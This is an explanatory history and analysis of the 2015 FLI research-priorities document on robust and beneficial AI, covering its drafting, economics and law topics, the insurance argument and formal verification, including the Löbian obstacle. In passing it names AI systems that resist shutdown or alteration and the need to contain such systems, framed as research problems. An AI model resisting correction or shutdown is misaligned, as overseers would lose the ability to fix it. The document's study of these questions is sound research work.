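# The 2015 Research Priorities Document for Robust and Beneficial AI

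## What is the document, and how was it written?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a twelve-page list of research questions by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published it in January 2015 with a short open letter on artificial intelligence, which thousands of people signed. The priorities document describes in more detail what economists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists could start studying so that AI would turn out well.

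The two adjectives in the title describe the authors' aims. AI is beneficial when society gains from it, and robust, in their sense, when those gains are guaranteed. They put robustness more plainly as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They wrote that the field had until then mostly developed techniques that were neutral about purpose. Their examples of what to study instead range from forecasting which jobs machines will take over to designing systems that do not resist shutdown, and they warned more than once against taking the list as complete.

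### AI research in 2014

According to the document, AI research had centred for about twenty years on agents, systems that perceive an environment and act in it. A self-driving car is an agent, and so is a program that trades shares. Researchers judged an agent's intelligence by the quality of its decisions, plans and inferences, a standard close to the economist's idea of rationality. This matters throughout the document because, if engineers build a machine to pursue an objective as effectively as possible, a great deal depends on whether they gave it the right objective.

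Researchers had also moved towards statistical learning, in which a program works out its behaviour from data rather than only from rules written by a programmer. In the few years before 2015, one branch of it, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had suddenly improved image and speech recognition. FLI's *AI FAQ* (2015) describes researchers as "repeatedly surprised" by such systems, and lists programs that solved the distorted-text puzzles designed to keep programs out, translated speech as people talked, and learned without instruction to play games that were new to them. The priorities document also lists machine translation, walking robots and question-answering as successes.

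Google bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014. It was then Google's largest European purchase, according to the biographies in FLI's conference booklet, *The Future of AI* (2015). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described a loop in which even small performance improvements had become worth large sums, attracting investment that funded more research. They took this as a reason to start working on safety questions immediately.

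### Who was already worried

The field's main learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had studied the long-term future of AI in 2008–09. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of leading researchers, who met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Much of their discussion concerned the "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves, so that people could no longer control the progress they had started. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about this and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, but its members also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.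 Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

Horvitz continued to pursue the subject, and in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) he explained that the panel had led to a much longer project at Stanford. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted both efforts, including the scepticism, near the end of the priorities document, and presented their own work as a natural continuation of the panel's. They defined the intelligence explosion a little more broadly, as rapid, sustained self-improvement by machines.

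The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was more worried. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether people could set the starting conditions of an intelligence explosion so that they would survive it. The priorities document cites the book about six times, only in the half on long-term research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name, had been working on similar questions for years. Its researchers used mathematics to study problems such as how a machine should reason about future versions of itself and how to specify goals that are safe to give it.

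FLI was the newcomer, started in 2014 by Tegmark with the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the statistics student Viktoriya Krakovna, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It had no paid staff at the time of the letter. Open Philanthropy, which later added money to FLI's grants, called it "an all-volunteer organization" and thought this somewhat risky.

Bostrom, MIRI and FLI worried mostly about AI systems' goals. FLI's FAQ gives the example of a machine told to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco, with no other constraint. It could do so by closing every bridge from five to ten in the morning, which would stop cars from entering the city. This would meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose. Making an AI system's goals agree with what people want is now called value alignment, but in the January 2015 text Russell, Dewey and Tegmark still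 put "aligning" in quotation marks.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Several dozen people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". FLI kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule, so that nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The conference aimed to identify promising research directions, according to FLI's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had also co-founded, funded and organised it.

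The conference brought together people who did not usually meet. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the scientific committee, along with Horvitz, his AAAI co-chair Bart Selman, and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig. The programme opened with a morning of review talks, followed by one session each on the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke in the third session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky was on the panel. The early afternoons were free for discussion on the beach. FLI later reported that most of the AI researchers present put the odds of human-level AI within the century above 50%, but these researchers had chosen to attend such a meeting, so their views may not represent the field.

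Drafting of the document probably began before the San Juan conference. The reference list of the January text includes a website accessed on 27 November 2014, five weeks before the meeting, though the drafters could have copied that entry from an older bibliography. CSER's news item of 15 January, *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), describes the paper as a result of the conference. The authors later made the more modest claim that they drafted it "with input from the attendees". Some material certainly passed between the conference and the document. The conference programme remarks that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. The document's section on law includes the same remark, with 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits.

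### From open letter to journal article

FLI released the letter on Sunday 11 January 2015. CSER posted the full text that day, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and a press report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society also dates the release to Sunday. Many newspapers ran the story on Monday, which is why some accounts give the 11th and others the 12th.

On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. He cited the letter as his reason, saying in the announcement, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). On 22 January FLI invited researchers to apply for the first grants.

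The January version of the priorities document is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015". The letter had referred to an attached document from its first day, so this text is a revision, and its first footnote refers to an "initial version". It is the version to consult for what applicants for the 2015 grants saw.

AAAI's quarterly, *AI Magazine*, printed a revised version in its Winter 2015 issue, officially dated 31 December, with the open letter at the front. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) fills ten pages and keeps the structure of the January version, with changes of wording and emphasis. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark posted the article to the preprint server arXiv on 10 February 2016, again with small changes. The arXiv copy (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) is the easiest to find today.

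FLI's page for the open letter gives its publication date as 28 October 2015, more than nine months too late. FLI's pages about the conference and the FAQ are both dated 12 October 2015, so these are probably the dates when somebody uploaded old material to a new website.

### Authors and contributors

Russell, the senior figure in AI among the three, was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Norvig. He also sat on FLI's advisory board. Dewey studied machine superintelligence as a fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and had earlier worked at Google and Intel. Tegmark, a professor of physics at MIT, was FLI's president.

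A footnote in the January version also credits János Kramár and Richard Mallah with "major input". Kramár had studied mathematics and statistics and had joined FLI as a researcher and event organiser. He had spent part of the summer of 2010 as a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner, and in 2014 he ran two workshops in Boston on MIRI's research problems. Mallah led AI research at the software firm Cambridge Semantics and had worked on risk management at the investment company BlackRock during the financial crisis.

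The same footnote lists seventeen other people who gave feedback. Most were established AI academics or heads of industrial research, including Selman, Horvitz, AAAI president Tom Dietterich, Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Others worked on the economics of automation, including Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and James Manyika of McKinsey. The list also includes law professor Ryan Calo, Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons, and MIRI director Luke Muehlhauser. Fifteen of the seventeen appear in the caption to the conference's group photograph, so most of the reviewers were people FLI had invited to Puerto Rico. Their range of specialities matches the range of subjects in the document.

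### Three texts with similar names

Three FLI texts with different purposes are easy to confuse. The open letter and the priorities document share a title, and the third text begins with nearly the same paragraphs as the priorities document.

The open letter, which is the text people signed, has four paragraphs. It recommends "expanded research" to make AI robust and beneficial, says this research can begin now, and refers readers to the attachment for examples. It does not mention superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and it contains no technical proposal.

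The priorities document was attached to an open letter, and fewer people seem to have read it than the letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons, was pleased that the document included its subject but complained within days that the press had produced few serious reviews.

The longer survey, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, expands the priorities document for prospective grant applicants. Its writers hoped that "potential grantees" would not feel discouraged from proposing topics missing from the list. They kept the division into verification, validity, security and control, drew heavily on MIRI's research agenda, and added chapters on forecasting and policy. The survey is undated. Open Philanthropy dates the expanded document to early 2015, alongside the call for proposals, but FLI's current web page for the survey is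 dated 25 January 2016.

### Who signed, and how many

CSER counted over 70 signatories on 11 January 2015 and described them all as AI scientists or AI safety researchers. On 18 January, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported more than 4,000. The count was nearly 7,000 when *AI Magazine*'s last issue of the year went to press, and the February 2016 copy of the article gives over 8,000. In September 2026, FLI's page showed 11,251, though a paragraph on the same page still gave the figure as "over 8,000".

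The early names are more informative than the total number of signatures. *AI Magazine* reproduced them in the order of signing, beginning with Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman. The deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio appear soon after. Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak are further down the list, and Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and several MIRI researchers are below them. These people disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Thousands more signed later. The editor's note to the printed letter lists journalists, artists, filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals alongside the computer scientists, so the totals do not measure opinion among AI researchers.

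Signatories of the open letter endorsed more research on robust and beneficial AI, and accepted that the attached priorities document gave useful examples of it. A signatory could think half of the examples premature and still sign in good conscience, so the signatures don't show detailed agreement with the document. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote in the published version that the signatures were "in support of the research priorities outlined here", which is more than the letter required.

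## How did it divide short-term from long-term research?

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* divides its examples into short-term and long-term research by how capable the AI would be, and puts no dates on either. The long-term half starts from some AI researchers' ambition to build systems that learn from experience as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. It collects the extra research that would be worthwhile if this might succeed "in the foreseeable future". The short-term half covers what was worth studying anyway. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted people to start on both halves at once.

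The January version and the published version have the same structure:

| Subject | Short-term half | Long-term half |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Jobs, markets, policy, economic measures | No section |
| Law and ethics | Liability, machine ethics, weapons, privacy, professional ethics | No section |
| Verification | Proving that a system meets a formal specification | The same for systems that modify themselves |
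| Validity | Deciding what good behaviour is in each application | Giving very capable systems the right values |
| Security | Keeping attackers out | Also containing the AI system itself |
| Control | Passing control between person and machine, as in a self-driving car | Building systems that do not resist shutdown |

### The four computer science headings

Each of the four headings covers one way an AI system can fail to do what people want. Three of them come with a question written as if an engineer were asking it.

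- Verification is the problem of proving that a system has certain formal properties, which means properties stated exactly enough to allow a proof. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is the problem of ensuring that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security is the problem of preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system.
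- Control is the problem of keeping meaningful human control over the system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Suppose a self-driving car has two formal requirements, never to exceed the speed limit and never to hit anything. Proving that its software meets both would be verification. A car that never leaves the garage also meets both, but it fails on validity because it doesn't take anyone anywhere. Security fails if a stranger can steer the car by sending it false signals, and control fails if the passenger cannot take the wheel when something goes wrong.

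The questions about verification and validity come from software engineering. Gilstrap, in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, a paper on methods for NASA, credits them to a 1984 article by Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the aerospace company TRW. Boehm worded them as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" They may be older, since Boehm (1979) had covered the same subject at a conference, in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*.

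AI researchers had adopted the pair by 1987 for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement in a field such as medicine or tax. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) quotes the phrases "building the system right" and "building the right system" from a 1987 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues. With "system" in place of "product", this is almost exactly the wording that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used. They named no source for it in either version, perhaps because the phrase had been in use for so long.

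Boehm had also made the argument behind the validity heading. In *Software Engineering* (1979), he argued that an engineer who accepts an arbitrary specification and writes a program that satisfies it has not done the whole job, because the result must also be useful to people. He described an order-processing project whose programmers did "a beautiful job" of structuring their code but had not thought enough about what the whole system was for. The finished system was less efficient and more frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced.

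Russell, Dewey and Tegmark broadened the idea of validation somewhat. One official definition that Gilstrap quotes describes validation as comparing the finished program with its requirements, and the car in the garage would pass that test. Validity in the priorities document concerns a system that meets every requirement and still does something nobody wanted. It also covers consequences for anyone, whereas Boehm's project failed its own users.

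The question about fixing a wrongly built system probably originated in the research priorities document. Boehm's pair of questions, as Gilstrap gives it, doesn't include it. O'Keefe and O'Leary set out five levels of quality for an expert system (verification, validation, credibility, assessment and evaluation), and none of them concerns repairing a system in use. Someone may have made the joke earlier without it being recorded in this literature.

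Software engineers knew this problem as maintenance. Boehm reported a survey of 487 business computing departments in which maintenance took 49% of all software effort and development only 43%. Repairs took a lot of work, but the programs did not resist them. The long-term half of the priorities document covers systems that would have a reason to avoid being altered, which makes the third question more serious for them than for a self-driving car.

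### Jobs and markets

The economics section has four items, beginning with forecasts of the labour market. The research priorities document asks when and in what order machines would take over various jobs, and how this would affect the wages of less skilled workers, creative professionals and information workers. It notes the view that AI would make humanity much richer as a whole. But automation might also push incomes further towards a power law, in which a few people receive a very large share of the total, and the resulting gaps might follow lines of race, class and gender.

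The item on market disruption concerns finance, insurance and consumer markets, where AI programs could learn to predict how people and prices behave. The document suggests looking for markets that are complex and where the rewards for handling that complexity are high.

On AI's economic effects, the 2015 research priorities document gives the most space to policy. Governments could encourage industries that need many workers, or use wealth generated by AI to support people without enough work. The measures it lists for comparison include apprenticeships, infrastructure projects, the minimum wage, taxes and a basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone. It also cites groups that have lived securely without working, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar, and raises the question of what makes such groups flourish. It distinguishes leisure from unemployment,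 which it links closely to unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation.

The last item is economic measurement. Real GDP per person, the usual measure of prosperity, might not capture the gains and losses in a heavily automated economy, which would make it a poor guide for policy.

Forecasts about jobs are hard to check even afterwards. A count of layoffs, for example, leaves out people whom employers would otherwise have hired. Even when the figures show a change, AI may not be the cause. The research priorities document noted disagreement about how to separate AI's effects from those of other information technology.

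### Law and ethics

Under liability, the document asks which legal framework would best secure the safety benefits of self-driving cars and drones, and whether existing software and internet law could cover AI or AI would need its own. Governments would need technical advice in either case, and the document mentions law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission in the United States.

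In this section, machine ethics means the trade-offs that engineers must build into a machine. The example is a vehicle that has to weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against near-certain and expensive damage to property. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* asks whether national standards should cover such choices, and how lawyers and ethicists should involve the public.

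Autonomous weapons have the longest entry. It covers whether they could comply with humanitarian law and, if states wanted to ban them, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough and enforce the ban. If states allowed them, there would be further questions about how they would fit into a chain of command and what "meaningful human control" would amount to. The entry also includes the concern that such weapons might make governments more willing to fight, or might start battles by accident. It became stronger during 2015. In the January version, the question about accountability was how to distribute responsibility and liability. In the published version, it was how to keep both attached to "specific human actors", and there was a new question about whether oppressors and terrorists would favour such weapons.

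The entry on privacy covers how the right to privacy should apply once AI systems can interpret data from cameras, phone lines and emails. The entry on professional ethics is about the role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI. It mostly lists existing efforts, such as the AAAI panel and a set of British principles for robotics from 2011.

The section ends with a short checklist for judging any AI policy: whether outsiders can verify compliance, whether a government can enforce it, whether it reduces risk without stifling useful technology, whether governments would adopt it, and whether they could adapt it later. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did not apply these tests to any policy.

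### Why economics and law have no long-term half

The document does not explain why it leaves these subjects out of the long-term half. One likely reason is that the short-term label fit economics only loosely. A society in which large numbers of people no longer need to work, like the citizens of Qatar, is not obviously a short-term prospect, and neither is an economy so automated that GDP stops being informative. The short-term section on economics already covers these possibilities, so a long-term one might have repeated it.

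The computer science research was easier to divide into short-term and long-term work, because some of its problems become different problems as systems grow more capable. For example, a program that rewrites itself many times raises a difficulty in logic that an ordinary program does not, and the document names this difficulty and cites papers on it.

Lack of space may also have mattered. FLI's longer survey has chapters on forecasting and policy, so it evidently did not treat long-term research as work for computer scientists alone.

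Still, the omitted questions are important. If machines could do most intellectual work, it would matter a great deal who owned them and whether states were racing to build them. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) list the effects of advanced AI on international security, races and power among the long-term issues that researchers had taken up by then. They cite a 2018 research agenda on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey was a fellow when he co-wrote the priorities document.

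### The home insurance argument

In 2015 many AI researchers doubted that human-level AI would arrive in any period worth planning for. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that modest spending on long-term research was still justified. The chance of human-level AI "need not be high, merely non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire justifies modest spending on home insurance.

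To show that the chance was not negligible, the document cites two confident mistakes. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". The published version adds that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford spoke. Both examples are of excessive doubt, and one could make an equally long list of inventions that experts promised and nobody delivered. But the argument requires only that flat dismissal be risky, and two mistakes by eminent people are reasonable evidence of that.

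A small calculation shows how the argument works. The numbers are invented. Say there is a 1% chance that human-level AI arrives within the period of interest, and a 10% chance that it then causes a disaster unless somebody has done extra research. Say the disaster would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly one year of the world's economic output. The expected loss is

0.01 × 0.10 × $100 trillion = $100 billion.

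Suppose a $10 million research programme, the size of Musk's gift, would reduce this risk by one thousandth. Its expected benefit would be $100 million, ten times its cost, so it would be worth funding even though, on these numbers, human-level AI will almost certainly not arrive in the period.

The result depends just as heavily on the assumption that the programme removes one thousandth of the risk. If it removes only one part in 100,000, its expected benefit is $1 million and it loses money. It breaks even at one part in 10,000. If early research achieves nothing, the benefit is zero whatever the chance of human-level AI. The insurance argument includes no estimate of how much risk the research would remove.

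Home insurance is a misleading comparison for research on AI systems that nobody has built. An insurance policy fixes the payout in advance, and the insurer can estimate the risk from records of many past fires. The research has no fixed payout and no such records. It is closer to paying an inventor to work on a smoke alarm before anyone has seen a fire.

The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng made this kind of objection in 2015. He compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and asked, as Prunkl and Whittlestone quote him, "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" His objection is about whether early work is useful, so it applies even if human-level AI is quite likely.

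One of the document's own citations can be used to answer Ng. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests that an AI system might learn what people want by watching what they do, and cites a paper that Ng wrote with Russell in 2000. Fifteen years later, that paper had turned out to be relevant to the long-term problem. This is a single favourable case, chosen with hindsight, so it doesn't show how often early work pays off, but it does make it hard to maintain that early work never can.

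The insurance argument also doesn't establish which long-term topics to study, since each has its own chance of being useful and the argument would support a quite different list equally well. It is weakest for research that only matters if very capable systems appear, such as proofs about programs that rewrite themselves. Some other topics hardly need it. Verified low-level software, as the document points out, removes whole classes of bugs from any system, and it would be worth having even if human-level AI never came. FLI's grant rules that year favoured work that would still hold for far more capable AI, which is one way of looking for research that is useful in both the short and long term.

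Even a programme that passes the calculation has to compete with other uses of the money. If someone could do more good by spending the same $10 million on privacy or weapons research, they should do that, and the insurance argument is consistent with this. The document asked only for a "modest" commitment, a small share of the field's effort at a time when very little went to these problems, and the insurance argument is good enough to support that request.

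### The quarrel over near-term and long-term

Within two years, people were dividing researchers, as well as research, into short-term and long-term groups. Baum (2016) described AI experts as split between those who wanted action against superintelligent computers now, even if the machines were centuries away, and those who found the fear premature and preferred to work on existing AI. He thought some measures would address both kinds of threat at once.

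Several people connected with the priorities document later took opposing views on how much long-term concerns matter. Calo, who had given feedback on it, co-wrote a 2016 article in *Nature* with Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the article as an example of the view that long-term concerns are overblown and distract from real problems, and Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* for the opposite view, that the long-term problems dwarf the near-term ones. The short-term half of the document quotes a 1994 warning by Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld that society will reject autonomous agents unless there are credible ways to make them safe. In 2016, Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat.

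Etzioni cited a survey suggesting that few experts expected such systems soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied, in line with the insurance argument, that Bostrom's case for concern had never assumed they would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk in advance, and that neither saw this because the discussion focused on dates.

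Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". He proposed distinguishing instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and "societalists", who develop it for the benefit of society, and he sided with the societalists. His proposal suits the priorities document well, since the document criticized AI research for having been neutral about purpose, and both its short-term and long-term priorities are societalist in Baum's sense.

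In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called it a mistake to see immediate problems, such as privacy and biased algorithms, as disconnected from the risks of AI with broad superhuman abilities. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had already connected the two in computer science. They used the same four headings for short-term and long-term research, and presented much of the long-term work as an extension of the short-term work. They did not make a similar connection in economics and law.

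Prunkl and Whittlestone found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects on society lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree and can vary separately. An AI system that exists today could have effects that last for generations, for example if it deepened an inequality that then became impossible to reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected effects like these because neither label fits them.

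Under their scheme, the 2015 division is clear for the handover from autopilot to driver, which is near-term in all four senses, and for an intelligence explosion, which is long-term in all four. It is less clear for the economics section, which covers the risk that incomes will drift towards a power law. That risk is a possibly lasting effect of fairly ordinary automation, so it is close to the neglected category. The document therefore did contain such questions, but not under its long-term heading.

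The division still has some merit. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that researchers have different priorities based on real disagreements, and that it helps to have names for these priorities. Work on extreme risks and work on well-understood problems do compete when money and time are short. The separation also served a practical purpose in 2015. A researcher who thought human-level AI was a fantasy could reject the insurance argument, ignore the second half and still find plenty to do in the first. If the document had mixed proofs about self-modifying programs with questions about car insurance, that researcher might have stopped reading.

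The drawback of dividing research by capability is that the boundary moves as systems improve. A problem classed as long-term becomes a problem with current products, and the label then makes it seem less urgent than it is.

Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel and commented on the priorities document, later co-wrote a list of ten recommendations that was not divided into short-term and long-term. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) described a "growing divide" between short-term and long-term concerns and called both critically important. Its list put jobs seventh and catastrophic outcomes, including the permanent loss of human control over AI, tenth. The ninth recommendation covers slow psychological and cultural effects, such as people's dependence on AI companions, which would have had no obvious place in either half of the 2015 document.

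## What did it ask of verification?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted verification above all for safety-critical AI systems, such as self-driving cars.

### Proofs about programs

Programmers usually test a program by running it on some inputs and checking the results. Testing finds errors, but it doesn't show what the program does on inputs nobody tried. Formal verification treats the program as a mathematical object and proves a theorem that covers every input.

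Suppose a car has a speed limiter that receives a requested speed and a maximum. If the request is no higher than the maximum, the limiter outputs the request, and otherwise it outputs the maximum. To prove that the output never exceeds the maximum, we can check both cases. In the first, the output is a request no higher than the maximum, and in the second it is the maximum itself. These are the only cases, so the property holds for every possible request.

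Proofs about real programs run to thousands of steps, too many for people to check reliably. So engineers write them in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. The theorem still depends on a specification, which states the desired property exactly, and on a model of the computer that runs the program, and people have to get both right.

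The document's main example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the program that shares out memory and processor time among the others, so a bug in it can crash the whole machine. In 2009, seL4's developers proved that its code matches a formal specification, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called "a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations". The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Few organisations have the resources to write 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

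An AI system running on a verified kernel would at least not fail because of a fault in the kernel. The document also expressed hope for proofs about the design of the AI system itself, built from guarantees about its parts. It took these parts from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which divides an agent into modules that predict, estimate the state of the world, rank outcomes, choose actions and learn.

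For example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second. Its designers have proved that the camera module reports any stationary obstacle within 0.1 seconds of its coming within 50 metres, and that the brakes stop the car within 45 metres of a report. The car covers at most 2 metres before the report and 45 after it, so it stops at least 3 metres short. The designers can show this without analysing the whole car at once. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that researchers lacked the formal "algebra" to define and compare designs for more complicated agents, whose parts overlap or supervise each other.

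### Why AI systems are harder to verify

In the car example, the guarantee about the camera is much harder to obtain than the arithmetic that follows. The seL4 proof assumes a fixed machine whose behaviour engineers have documented. But a robot or a car works in surroundings its designer knows only partly, and nobody can write down a complete model of a street.

To get around this, the document suggested verifying that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For example, engineers might prove that a car brakes whenever it has detected a pedestrian ahead. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the car will detect the pedestrian.

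Designers often handle what they don't know by letting the system learn from data, so no programmer has written the rule that needs checking. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees for this case, known as "probably approximately correct" bounds. Each bound has a tolerated error rate, ε, and a probability, δ, that the guarantee fails because the training examples happened to be unrepresentative. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark objected that most of these bounds apply only to unrealistically simple settings, and even there require "prohibitively large sample sizes".

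The document gives no figures, so this illustration uses invented numbers and a textbook bound. A learner picks one rule from a finite collection H, and the rule makes no mistakes on m training examples. The examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the rule will later be applied to.

1. A rule with a true error rate above ε gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
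2. There are |H| rules in the collection, so the probability that any of the bad ones gets all m examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A neural network with one million 32-bit parameters, tiny by today's standards, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the bound requires 100 × (22.2 million + 6.9), or about 2.2 billion independent examples. Almost all of that comes from the size of the network. Reducing δ to one in a billion would add only about 1,400 examples, but lowering the tolerated error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million would raise the total to 22 trillion.

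In practice, networks often perform well after far fewer examples than the bound requires. The bound is higher because it has to guarantee accuracy for every possible source of data and every rule that fits, including the worst. The guarantee is also modest. A car that is right 99% of the time is not safe, and the guarantee no longer holds when the car drives somewhere unlike the places in its training data.

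The January version suggested extending work on Bayesian quadrature, a way of estimating a numerical total and the estimate's likely error. The published version dropped this suggestion. Both versions mention partial programs, in which a designer fixes part of the code and lets the system learn the rest. Some of such a system's behavior can be proved. For example, if a fixed speed limiter stands between a learned driving program and the engine, the car will never receive a command to exceed the maximum speed, whatever the driving program has learned.

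### Systems that modify themselves

The main new verification problem in the long-term half of the document is how to verify an AI system that rewrites or replaces itself many times. Ideally, a guarantee established for the first version would also hold for all later ones.

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, since the successor is supposed to think of things that the agent can't. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents*, an explanation of MIRI's work on such agents, uses the name "Vingean principle" for the idea that an agent should not have to know exactly what its successors will do. The agent therefore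 needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe. That argument fails as follows, where □φ means "there is a proof of φ in T".

1. The successor will take an action only if □φ holds, where φ is the statement that the action is safe.
2. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the agent has to prove □φ → φ for every such action. In words, if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe. This amounts to T affirming its own soundness.
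3. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ.
4. So the agent can prove of every action that it is safe, without examining any of them. The same reasoning with "0 = 1" in place of φ shows that a theory that affirms its own soundness in general can prove anything at all.

An agent with a consistent theory therefore can't approve an equal in this way. The third step is the surprising one. Its short proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. In T, ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ, which means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

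1. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ is provable, it is also provable that ψ is provable. Putting this together with the previous step, φ is provable. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. With the supposition, T proves □ψ → φ. But this is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and from □ψ and □ψ → φ it proves φ.

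Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mentioned the difficulty in one sentence and attributed it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction. They took it from MIRI's research, where it is called the "Löbian obstacle". It prevents an agent from trusting all of a successor's reasoning, but the agent can still inspect a particular program and prove that it never does a particular thing.

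The document cites "Vingean Reflection", a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2015), the paper is about making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that reason by formal proof, though they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

One partial remedy is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the statement that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the statement that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄. After five replacements, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve any successor. Each version can also prove less than the one before, although it is meant to be an improvement. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried another approach, in which all the agents use the same theory. It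 contains an unspecified number that falls by one at each replacement. Because nobody ever fixes the number, the theory never visibly weakens, but the number corresponds to nothing in the world the agent acts in.

An agent can also trust its successor too much. If its goal is for someone to eventually press a button, and it can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, it may not press the button itself. The successor may reason the same way. If every agent does, the button is never pressed, even though each had a proof that it would be. MIRI researchers called this the procrastination paradox, and any remedy for the Löbian obstacle has to avoid it.

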